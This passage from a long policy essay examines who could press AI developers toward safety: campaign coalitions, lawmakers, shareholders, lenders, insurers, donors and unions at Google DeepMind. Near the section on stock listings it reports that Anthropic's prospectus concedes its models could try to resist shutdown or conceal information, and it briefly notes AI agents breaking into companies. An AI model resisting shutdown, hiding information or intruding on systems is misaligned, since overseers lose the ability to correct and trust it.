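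Experts also lack leverage. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and political influence. In Britain, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1 in ministers' AI meetings at the technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, according to an analysis of meeting records by lgonza and a co-author. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined. The records show who got access, but not what ministers did as a result. To correct this imbalance, the AI safety field would need allies who can withhold work, money, custom or votes, whether or not they know much about AI.

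The table applies the four arguments to particular people.

| | Right to a say | Useful knowledge | Consent that lasts | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderator in Nairobi | Strong | Strong on how the work harms people | Weak | Weak unless moderators organise |
| Hospital nurse | Strong if AI treats patients | Strong on how tools fail on a ward | Some, as a voter | Some, through a union |
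| Senator who opposes AI regulation | Same as any citizen | Some, on what can pass | Strong | Strong |
| Manager of a large pension fund | Same as any citizen | Some, on company finances | Weak | Strong |

McCoy cites a rule among left-wing organisers that a campaign should be built around the people most affected, because they will fight hardest. This argument is about leverage rather than rights, and content moderators are a difficult case for it. A moderator who reviews traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour has more reason to fight than a fund manager but far less ability to hurt the company.

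### The case for a broad coalition

Transformer argues that AI safety can't succeed without "normies", slang for ordinary people outside a subculture. It accepts that the field once had a reason to avoid publicity, because talk of superintelligent AI might encourage people to build it. Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject did help inspire the founding of OpenAI. But by working in private, the field left the public debate to lobbyists, populists and angry individuals.

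A march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. In a poll that Transformer cites, extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI, so a coalition would start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Transformer describes the larger dangers as extensions of these worries, since someone who fears being replaced at work may also see why people in general could lose influence to machines.

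McCoy adds that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that organised groups will decide what is in it. Some of the field's founders have started trying to reach people outside it. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, long treated public persuasion as a distraction, but they have since written a popular book on extinction risk and met Senator Bernie Sanders.

### The case against a movement

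Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, had argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that such a movement would do more harm than good. One of his reasons is that useful AI policy keeps changing, while a movement forms around fixed demands and its members may see any change as betrayal. If campaigners had united behind a limit of 10²⁵ calculations for training a model, they would now be defending an unworkable rule. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, but AI safety has no similar count.

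Campaigners could avoid part of this problem by demanding powers instead of technical limits. In March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, a demand that would still make sense if the technology changed. The public also has more evidence than when Leicht wrote, because AI agents have since broken into real companies. But the number of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety, since it could rise simply because companies report more of them.

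Leicht also expects other causes to take over, because most people who joined would care more about jobs, inequality or the environment than about losing control of AI. Politicians could then satisfy them with laws that did nothing to prevent catastrophes. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI safety, told Transformer he had similar doubts about allying with anti-AI groups, citing their claims about data centres' water use. The worry is reasonable if the only goal is to prevent catastrophe, but much weaker if people have a right to take part, because that right would include changing the priorities.

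Finally, a movement could damage the credibility of both the public and the experts. Leicht thinks 99 senators voted against overriding state AI laws in 2025 because they believed public opposition was genuine. If safety donors had organised that opposition, the industry could have called it astroturfing, a paid campaign that poses as a spontaneous one. Opponents would also blame moderate experts for anything reckless activists did.

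Some evidence supports this last fear. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack.

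Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the attack, arguing that a movement gives angry people something peaceful to do. A single attack can't show which view is right. Studies of protest suggest that radicals can help moderates, as long as the public can tell them apart. Insulate Britain annoyed drivers by blocking roads, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht doubts that AI safety would benefit in the same way, because its activists and policy experts might share donors.

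### Narrow groups instead

Leicht would rather see many small organisations that each represent particular people on a particular issue. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Artists could campaign on copyright and workers on employment. Such groups have their own reasons to act, so they are harder to take over or dismiss, and their mistakes don't discredit the whole field.

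Leicht's disagreement with Transformer is therefore narrower than their titles suggest. Both want people with everyday concerns to press for AI rules, and they disagree mainly about whether those people should do so in the name of AI safety. Leicht's plan is weak because none of his groups has much reason to fight for rules on losing control of AI. Artists, for example, could win payment for their work while the models remained just as dangerous.

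PauseAI's American branch tries a compromise by welcoming people with any worry about AI, provided they support its call for a pause. This fixed demand makes the group harder to take over, but it excludes people who want safer AI without a pause, and the group could not easily drop the demand if it stopped being useful.

### Should campaigners stick to one subject?

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from July 2026, argues that AI safety advocates should avoid "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East, because it puts off people who might otherwise agree with them. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth in 2035 but keeps posting about zoning reform, and whose audience would begin to doubt the asteroid warning. The essay accepts that AI safety is itself political, since it asks governments to regulate rich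 companies and sign treaties. It recommends non-partisan organisations, public figures who keep their other causes to themselves, and allies in both parties.

One commenter objected that avoiding the left had already done harm, because safety-minded people who were less suspicious of business went to work for the AI companies and helped them race. The essay's author replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, and so rejects the field's basic premise that AI will transform the world. Another commenter pointed out that many people in AI safety think the other problems have the same root cause. If they are right, the astronomer's zoning posts are a misleading comparison.

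The essay is more convincing about immigration than about jobs. Job losses from AI result from the technology the field wants to regulate, so a campaigner who discusses them is still on topic. The argument for keeping allies in both parties holds whichever party controls Congress, because a law that only one party supports may not survive the next election.

### Telling lawmakers plainly

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, thinks that advocates need not appeal to popular worries or carefully maintain respectability. He devised a campaign for the advocacy group ControlAI, whose staff brief politicians directly on extinction risk and ask for their public support. Other experts had told the group that the subject was too extreme and suggested focusing on current issues. Alfour argues that politicians had mostly never heard the case and did not need much persuading.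 By February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed the campaign.

The review by lgonza and a co-author compares this record with that of eight other British campaigns. By May, after 16 months, ControlAI had 125 supporters, or about 94 a year, with roughly three staff working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, had gained about 45 a year. The reviewers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and disclose this conflict of interest. The campaigns also asked politicians for very different things.

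The figures are good evidence that politicians will listen to a plain warning about extinction, but weaker evidence that they will act on it. In the statement they signed, they noted that scientists and company heads regard extinction risk as a priority, and asked Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation. A politician can sign that without spending much time or losing many votes. Of the 125 politicians, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the rest sat in the House of Lords. ControlAI had had only about one documented meeting with a minister. Its supporters helped to propose the emergency shutdown power, but the House of Commons had not yet considered it when the review appeared.

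Alfour's approach brings more people into the debate, since elected politicians are not technical experts and answer to people who aren't either. But his campaign defines the danger before approaching politicians, so it offers little to someone who thinks outsiders should help decide which dangers matter.

### Do present harms and catastrophes share a cause?

People who want to unite the two agendas often argue that both problems come from concentrated power. The externality described earlier, in which a company keeps the profits while others share the danger, could explain both why it releases a biased hiring tool and why it trains a model it may not be able to control. McCoy calls unaccountable investors and executives the disease, and job losses and surveillance its symptoms.

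The argument is strongest for measures that make a company answer to someone else. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told McLean that both communities want more testing, independent audits and minimum standards before release. Their research also overlaps. Roytburg and Miller note that both are trying to make AI less opaque: ethicists want companies to explain automated decisions, and safety researchers study the inner workings of models.

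A shared cause doesn't mean that every remedy helps with both problems, as some of the measures discussed earlier show.

| Measure | Effect on concentrated power | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inspectors who can stop a release | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can run | May reduce it | May increase it, because nobody can withdraw the model |
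| Licences for a few trusted developers | Increases it | May reduce it |
| Taxes on AI profits | Reduce owners' gains | Little direct effect |

Some dangers would remain even if nobody held too much power. If researchers don't know how to control a very capable system, a cooperative or a public laboratory could lose control of it too. AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights organisation, writes in a position paper that AI that did not share human goals would raise "radically different governance problems".

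*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) describes two letters that illustrate the conflict. In July 2026, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta called for wider use of open-weight models. Four days later, a letter organised by employees of frontier developers and signed by more than 1,300 people asked the American government to support an international effort to slow development. Scott argues that neither letter challenges corporate power, since the first would spread the industry's products through the economy and the second could make the leading developers indispensable in writing the rules. As with a private agreement to slow down, the risk of protecting the leading companies is a reason to have a government write the rules, but only a weak reason to prefer a race.

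Ethicists also complain that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers reply that calls for justice are often too general for an engineer to act on. The two groups could campaign together for inspection without settling this dispute, but they would quarrel if they had to divide a fixed research budget or decide whether to ban open-weight models.

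### The climate comparison

Both sides use the climate movement as evidence. According to Transformer, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks the movement succeeded by uniting very different groups around one goal. Those groups linked immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* treats the movement as a warning, because climate change became one of the most partisan issues in American politics even though few messages are more universal than saving the planet. The essay attributes this to the fossil fuel industry's spending and to activists who also took up every other left-wing cause.

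British climate campaigners also formed a broad coalition. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law to cut emissions. More than 100 organisations joined, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The campaign led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, the world's first binding national climate law, which passed almost unanimously. The Act survived 14 years of Conservative-led government, although the Conservative leader promised in 2025 to repeal it.

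The United States passed its largest climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and Republicans cut back many of its tax credits three years later. The contrast with Britain supports the argument that rules need consent from both sides to last. The British coalition included many organisations with causes of their own but had a single clear demand, which counts against the idea that a broad coalition is enough to make an issue partisan. The two countries differ in many other ways, including the political strength of their oil and coal industries, so the comparison can't show that the demand explains the different outcomes.

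AI safety would find it hard to copy the Big Ask. Climate campaigners could agree on a quantity to reduce, but people who worry about copyright, chatbots for children or extinction have no shared equivalent. Climate scientists also agreed on the main facts much more than AI researchers agree about extinction. The climate movement took decades, during which global emissions kept rising. Someone who expects superintelligent AI within five years can't wait that long and may prefer direct briefings, while someone who expects it in thirty years has time to build a mass movement.

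### When the economists joined in

Economists have also joined the debate. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and that large job losses and large gains in living standards were both possible. They called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people. Within days the statement had almost 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

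The economists bring knowledge that the field needs. For decades, economists have studied the elasticity of substitution, which bears on whether AI complements workers or replaces them. But they are less independent of the industry than newcomers from another profession might seem. One of the four organisers, Anton Korinek, was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, and another, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed (Fortune, 2026). Their signatures may show that the companies' own experts share the concern, but they also make it harder to imagine the group agreeing on a demand that would cost those companies a lot.

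John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that the statement would have policymakers act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, replied that developers were already steering AI towards replacing people, so leaving them alone would not be neutral. His reply is a good answer to the idea that AI would otherwise develop undirected, but it doesn't address Cochrane's point about policymakers' ignorance, because the statement offers no policy to assess.

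Axios thinks the organisers got such wide agreement by keeping the text short and vague. The statement doesn't mention taxes, competition policy or who should own AI. It also leaves out the concentration of wealth, although one of the organisers, Ajay Agrawal, named that danger in the press release. It says economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act, and mentions workers only as people at risk of losing their jobs.

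## What could investors, executives and wealthy donors change?

The economists who signed the July statement have knowledge but little direct power over AI companies. Economic elites, the people who direct large amounts of capital, have more direct power. They include major owners, executives, fund managers and wealthy donors, and some could deny a developer money, computing capacity or customers.

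### Why owners might want restraint

Frontier developers spend far more than most companies could raise, so they depend on the people who decide where capital goes. Those people can act quickly. A bank, for example, can change its lending terms in weeks. Chief executives may also be able to reach a president who ignores petitions. Mukunda, writing for Bloomberg, describes a G7 summit where world leaders treated executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as equals.

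Many rich people would lose if one AI company came to dominate. A monopoly would hurt the investors who had backed its rivals, and the banks and manufacturers that had to buy from it. Several companies can profit in a large enough market, as they do in cloud services, so Mukunda goes too far in thinking that investors' valuations of AI companies make sense only if one becomes a monopolist. Microsoft might well be one of the companies that profit most, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that society won't permit a future in which a handful of companies take the profits from AI.

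Investors who own shares across the whole market have another reason to want AI developers to show restraint. Suppose a pension fund owns 2 per cent of every listed company, and one developer adds $50 billion to its own value by releasing a dangerous model that costs the other companies $80 billion. The fund gains $1 billion and loses $1.6 billion, a net loss of $600 million. A founder whose wealth is all in the developer shares in the gain but not the loss. However, the firm that manages the fund's money has much less reason to act than the fund does. If its fee is 0.05 per cent of assets a year, preventing the $600 million loss would earn it an extra $300,000 a year.

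### Who has a lever over a developer?

Being rich doesn't give someone a say in a particular company, and even owning a large part of it may not.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | Outvote all other stockholders on most matters | The trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of them needs a board committee's consent |
| Founders of Alphabet and Meta | Decide almost any vote | Little, apart from the law and their need for staff and customers |
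| Amazon and Google, as investors in Anthropic | Withhold computing capacity | They profit from Anthropic's growth |
| Large fund managers | Vote and meet directors privately | BlackRock has only 2.5 per cent of the votes at Alphabet |
| Investors in OpenAI's next funding round | Set conditions for their money | OpenAI can look for other investors |
| A billionaire with no stake | Donate, lobby and persuade | No formal power over the company |

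The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its stock market listing price. But Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by its business partners, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These partners get more influence from supplying chips and data centres than from owning shares.

Investors have the most leverage while a developer still needs their money. In 2025, SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI that could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. Investors can therefore influence how a developer governs itself, but in this case they wanted fewer limits on their returns. An investor could instead demand outside testing before each release, though the developer might then take money from someone who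 didn't require it.

### How shareholders voted on AI

Investors can put proposals, called shareholder resolutions, to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most fail, and even those that pass are usually not binding, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). Average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

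The table shows the percentage support for particular resolutions. The last column is an estimate from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) that excludes the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Company and subject | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: effect of data centres on climate goals | 20.1 | 18.4 | – |
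| Alphabet: oversight of data used for AI | 12.3 | 12.2 | 37.6 |
| Meta: oversight of data used for AI | 9.9 | 10.2 | – |
| Alphabet: AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| Alphabet: formal AI duties for the audit committee | – | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| IBM: an AI proposal | – | 2.4 | – |
| Alphabet: water use and AI | – | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Amazon: an AI advisory council focused on workers | – | 0.001 | – |

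The figure for IBM comes from Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). The others show how little outside shareholders can do at Alphabet. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes there, and Class B shares carry 8.36 billion. If all the Class B votes oppose a resolution, the most it can get is

(12.37 − 8.36) / 12.37 = 32.4 per cent

A resolution to give every Alphabet share one vote failed with 31.1 per cent of the vote. Nearly all the voters other than insiders appear to have supported it. This is a rough estimate that assumes insiders voted with the board, because Alphabet does not publish votes by class.

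Founders' extra votes don't fully explain why AI resolutions fail, though. Even without the Class B shares, no AI resolution at Alphabet would have passed. Amazon has no such shares, and its most popular AI resolution got less than a fifth of the vote. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a resolution identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. The sponsors of the audit committee proposal argued that it would assure shareholders that the board was overseeing material AI risks, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. In its reply, Alphabet cited the risk and compliance committee it had created in October 2025. Alphabet may have created the committee in response to investors' concerns, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

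Getting a shareholder resolution to a vote is also becoming harder. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission used to tell companies whether they would object to a resolution being left out, but they largely stopped doing this for the 2026 season. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the number of resolutions submitted across the market fell from 951 to about 789, and the share of those voted on that won a majority halved to about 7 per cent. Four of the twelve resolutions Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did.

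### Does investor pressure work in other fields?

Private conversations may achieve more than public votes. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 attempts by a large institutional investor to privately press American companies on environmental, social or governance issues between 1999 and 2009. About 18 per cent succeeded. Share prices tended to rise after successes and didn't fall after failures, so the pressure apparently cost shareholders nothing. Companies that worried about their reputation were more likely to agree, and investors succeeded more often on environmental and social issues when they worked together.

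A success rate of 18 per cent is respectable for letters and meetings, but it would probably be lower for frontier AI. The investor chose which companies to approach, and many of its requests must have cost them much less than delaying a model would. At most of the companies, outside shareholders could also vote out directors.

Investors who dislike what a company does can also sell their shares. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used a mathematical model to compare selling with voting. When concerned investors sell, the price falls a little and less concerned investors buy. Voting differs because each shareholder bears only a small part of a reform's cost, while the reform may greatly benefit other people.

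An investor who owns a fraction s of the company gains by voting for a reform if

λ × H > s × C

where C is the cost to the company, H is the harm avoided, and λ is the weight the investor gives to other people's losses compared with their own. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and avoids $3 billion of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000, so they would support the measure even if they cared a million times less about other people's money than their own. A founder with 1.4 per cent of the shares would lose $14 million and would need a λ of about half a per cent.

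Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that shareholder voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care at least slightly about others. If most are purely selfish, selling shares can do more, though neither usually solves the whole problem. Their argument assumes that the majority of investors can win a vote, which they can't at Alphabet or Meta because founders control most of the votes. A controlling founder who cared a great deal about safety could do more good than a majority of indifferent shareholders, but shareholders couldn't replace a founder who didn't care.

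### What the stock market listings change

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Six chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

OpenAI is still private. It confidentially filed for a listing in June, but Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026 because of the safety work still to be done, as Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. OpenAI had said in June that some of its plans would be easier as a private company. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).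 OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it could afford to wait.

Public shareholders gain little control over Anthropic, because the founders can outvote them on most proposals. The founders' special share is held by a company. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition starts, after which the share disappears. Anthropic's directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL, so shareholders still couldn't replace the whole board in one year.

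Investors get much more information when an AI developer goes public. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risks. In it, the company acknowledges that its models could try to "resist shutdown" or conceal information, as Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. American law lets investors sue over a material misstatement in a prospectus, so the company has a strong reason to be accurate. Listed companies also have to publish regular accounts, which makes it easier to see whether a developer can afford to slow down.

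But securities law protects investors, so it covers a danger to the public mainly when that danger could affect the share price. A long list of warnings also protects the company, because investors can't easily complain about a risk that it disclosed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal company.

A listing might also increase the pressure to grow. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company that had to consider the public benefit. On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares rose by more than 34 per cent that day, so investors weren't put off,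 though they may not have expected the promise to cost them much.

### Lenders and insurers

A lender can demand its money back if a borrower breaks the terms of the loan. Under the Equator Principles, which a group of banks adopted in 2003, borrowers for large infrastructure projects promise to limit environmental and social harm. Banks could write a similar clause into loans for data centres, requiring the owner to rent only to developers that let in outside inspectors. A small discount on interest would be a much weaker incentive, since a tenth of a percentage point on a $10 billion loan is worth $10 million a year.

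Lenders have less influence over the developers themselves, at least while the developers have plenty of cash. Lenders also care mainly about repayment, and a model that harmed the public but made its developer richer would make the loan safer.

Insurers would have to pay for an accident, so they have a better reason than shareholders to prevent one. Suppose a developer worth $1.1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $1.1 billion. If the law required the developer to insure against the damage beyond its own value, the premium would give it a reason to be more careful.

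Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might cause damage too large for the company to insure against, according to International Business Times. Some insurers are avoiding much smaller risks too. Since January 2026, standard policy wording in the United States has allowed them to exclude claims involving generative AI. An exclusion may discourage a hospital from buying an AI system or lead it to demand that the developer accept liability. But it gives the insurer no reason to inspect the system, because the insurer no longer pays when the system fails.

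Insurance can become a check, as it has in older industries. In the nineteenth century, Hartford Steam Boiler inspected the boilers it insured because it lost money when one exploded. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, though the law also caps their liability. AI insurance would probably need similar help from the government, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums.

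### Large customers

Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Together they provided about $8.3 billion. Losing one would hurt Anthropic but wouldn't threaten it. If all five asked for the same safeguards, Anthropic would find it hard to refuse.

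A contract could require the developer to report accidents, allow audits and keep an old model available while the customer tests a new one. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks and insurers to have rights of access and audit when a technology supplier supports a critical function. Such a legal duty solves a collective action problem, because no bank has to worry that a competitor will get the same model faster by accepting weaker terms.

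Customers can also push developers to be less careful, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use. Customers mostly care about their own business. A bank would want to know whether Claude leaked its data, but would have much less reason to ask how Anthropic tests a model that only Anthropic uses.

### Who pays for AI safety?

Wealthy donors have more influence over the AI safety field than over AI companies. The largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) estimated its total spending on the field at about $336 million. Much of the field's research might not exist without that money, since governments and universities showed little interest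 for years.

Donors have occasionally gained direct influence over a developer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director in 2021 and was one of the board members who dismissed Altman two years later. The influence gained through the donation did not last.

Some of the field's main donors also own stakes in the companies it studies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and has since moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many safety groups, was one of Anthropic's first investors. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works there.

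Anthropic's listing could make the field much more dependent on the company. Its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and many employees have also pledged shares. The founders' roughly 10 per cent of the company was worth about $110 billion at the offer price, so their promise covers about $88 billion. If 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $880 million, more than twice the total McAleese cited for Open Philanthropy. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that another 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Most of the founders' gifts may have to wait, because the founders can't freely sell their shares for up to a year.

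Research on medicine gives some reason to worry about funders' influence. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies paid for by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely than others to report favourable results. That is good evidence against letting Anthropic, or a fund it controls, pay for tests of Claude. It is weaker evidence against a former employee giving money to a university, but a researcher hoping for a grant may still hesitate to recommend a pause that would make the donor poorer.

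Donors don't always follow their financial interests. In March 2023 Tallinn signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, although he owned shares in Anthropic. The more serious danger may be what donors choose not to fund. People who became rich through AI companies could sincerely support research on controlling models but have little interest in research on breaking up the companies. That research could then go unfunded without anyone suppressing it.

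The field can protect itself to some extent. Donors can sell their shares and let independent panels choose the grants, and researchers can publish their sources of income. METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Public money would help most, because it would let researchers turn down a donor without losing their jobs.

### Would elites support reforms that cost them power?

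Critics expect rich people to support only reforms that leave them rich and in charge. In 2023 Lynn Forester de Rothschild, founder of the Council for Inclusive Capitalism, asked the leaders at Britain's AI summit to go beyond safety guardrails and reform the whole economic system. In *A New Kind of Capitalism*, she wanted each of them to sign a personal commitment to the common good. She didn't propose any particular tax, law or change in ownership.

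Similar promises have had little effect. In 2019, 181 American chief executives declared that their companies would serve workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who at each firm had approved the declaration. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said their board had not approved it. Chief executives would presumably have sought board approval if they had planned to change how their companies treated shareholders.

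Ownership can also give powerful people a reason to defend a company. Mukunda notes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of British MPs owned shares in the East India Company or took money from it. The company governed much of India until Britain took over its territory and army after the uprising of 1857.

Business owners have supported some important reforms. Before the 1910s, injured American workers usually had to prove in court that their employer had been negligent. Many employers backed laws that paid compensation without proof of fault, because the laws protected them from lawsuits and made costs predictable. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest producer of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, endorsed international limits. It expected to sell substitutes, and regulation seemed increasingly likely. The Montreal Protocol, agreed a year later, has eliminated nearly all production of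 those chemicals.

The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that even employers who supported social reform often did so because they were in a weak position. Some business leaders helped design America's Social Security system in 1935, but by then the Depression had reduced their influence and Congress was likely to pass some kind of reform anyway. On this view, public pressure came first and elite support made the reform easier.

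Investors might accept outside inspection of AI developers for similar reasons, especially if they expected the alternative to be strict liability or an emergency shutdown law. Inspection would also protect their other investments. They have much less reason to accept public ownership or higher taxes on capital. Workers' compensation and the Montreal Protocol made industry less dangerous without changing who owned it.

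## What power do workers and unions have?

Workers can pressure a company by refusing to work, even if they own none of it. They have more power when the company can't easily manage without them. Researchers and engineers at AI companies are scarce, and they know what their employers are building. AI companies also rely on contract workers to label training data and screen out violent or sexual content, but these workers are much easier to replace. Screenwriters, dockworkers and others whose employers adopt AI have no say over the models themselves, but their unions can negotiate how the models are used at work.

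### Google's staff and the Pentagon

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They wanted Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. Google announced that it would not renew its contract and published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. According to Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, employees across the industry learned from this that they could influence what their companies build.

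Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports. Maven had continued without Google, and the American military has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years but did little to stop Maven.

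In April 2026, Google was negotiating a deal for classified military work. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse it, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). They argued that Google could not know how the military used its models on classified networks, so the only safe course was to reject all such work. Google signed the deal anyway. According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the agreement reportedly excludes mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto what the government does. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, recalls that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in.

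Since 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had grown from about 85,000 employees to about 190,000, and the share who signed had fallen from nearly 5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The first Maven contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, so Google lost little money by giving it up. By 2026 its rivals were signing similar deals, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. Employees also had more reason to keep quiet, because Google had fired 28 people in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

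### The union drive at DeepMind

A petition gives employees no role in the next decision, so some staff at Google DeepMind in London want a union. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. They want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries, restore its 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give staff the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

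Google pointed out that there had been "no vote to unionise", since only people who had already joined the union took part. It refused to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. If such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can make an employer recognise them (The Star, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that at the start of December, the roughly 1,200 employees had yet to vote in a formal ballot, which the union would win with more yes votes than no votes.

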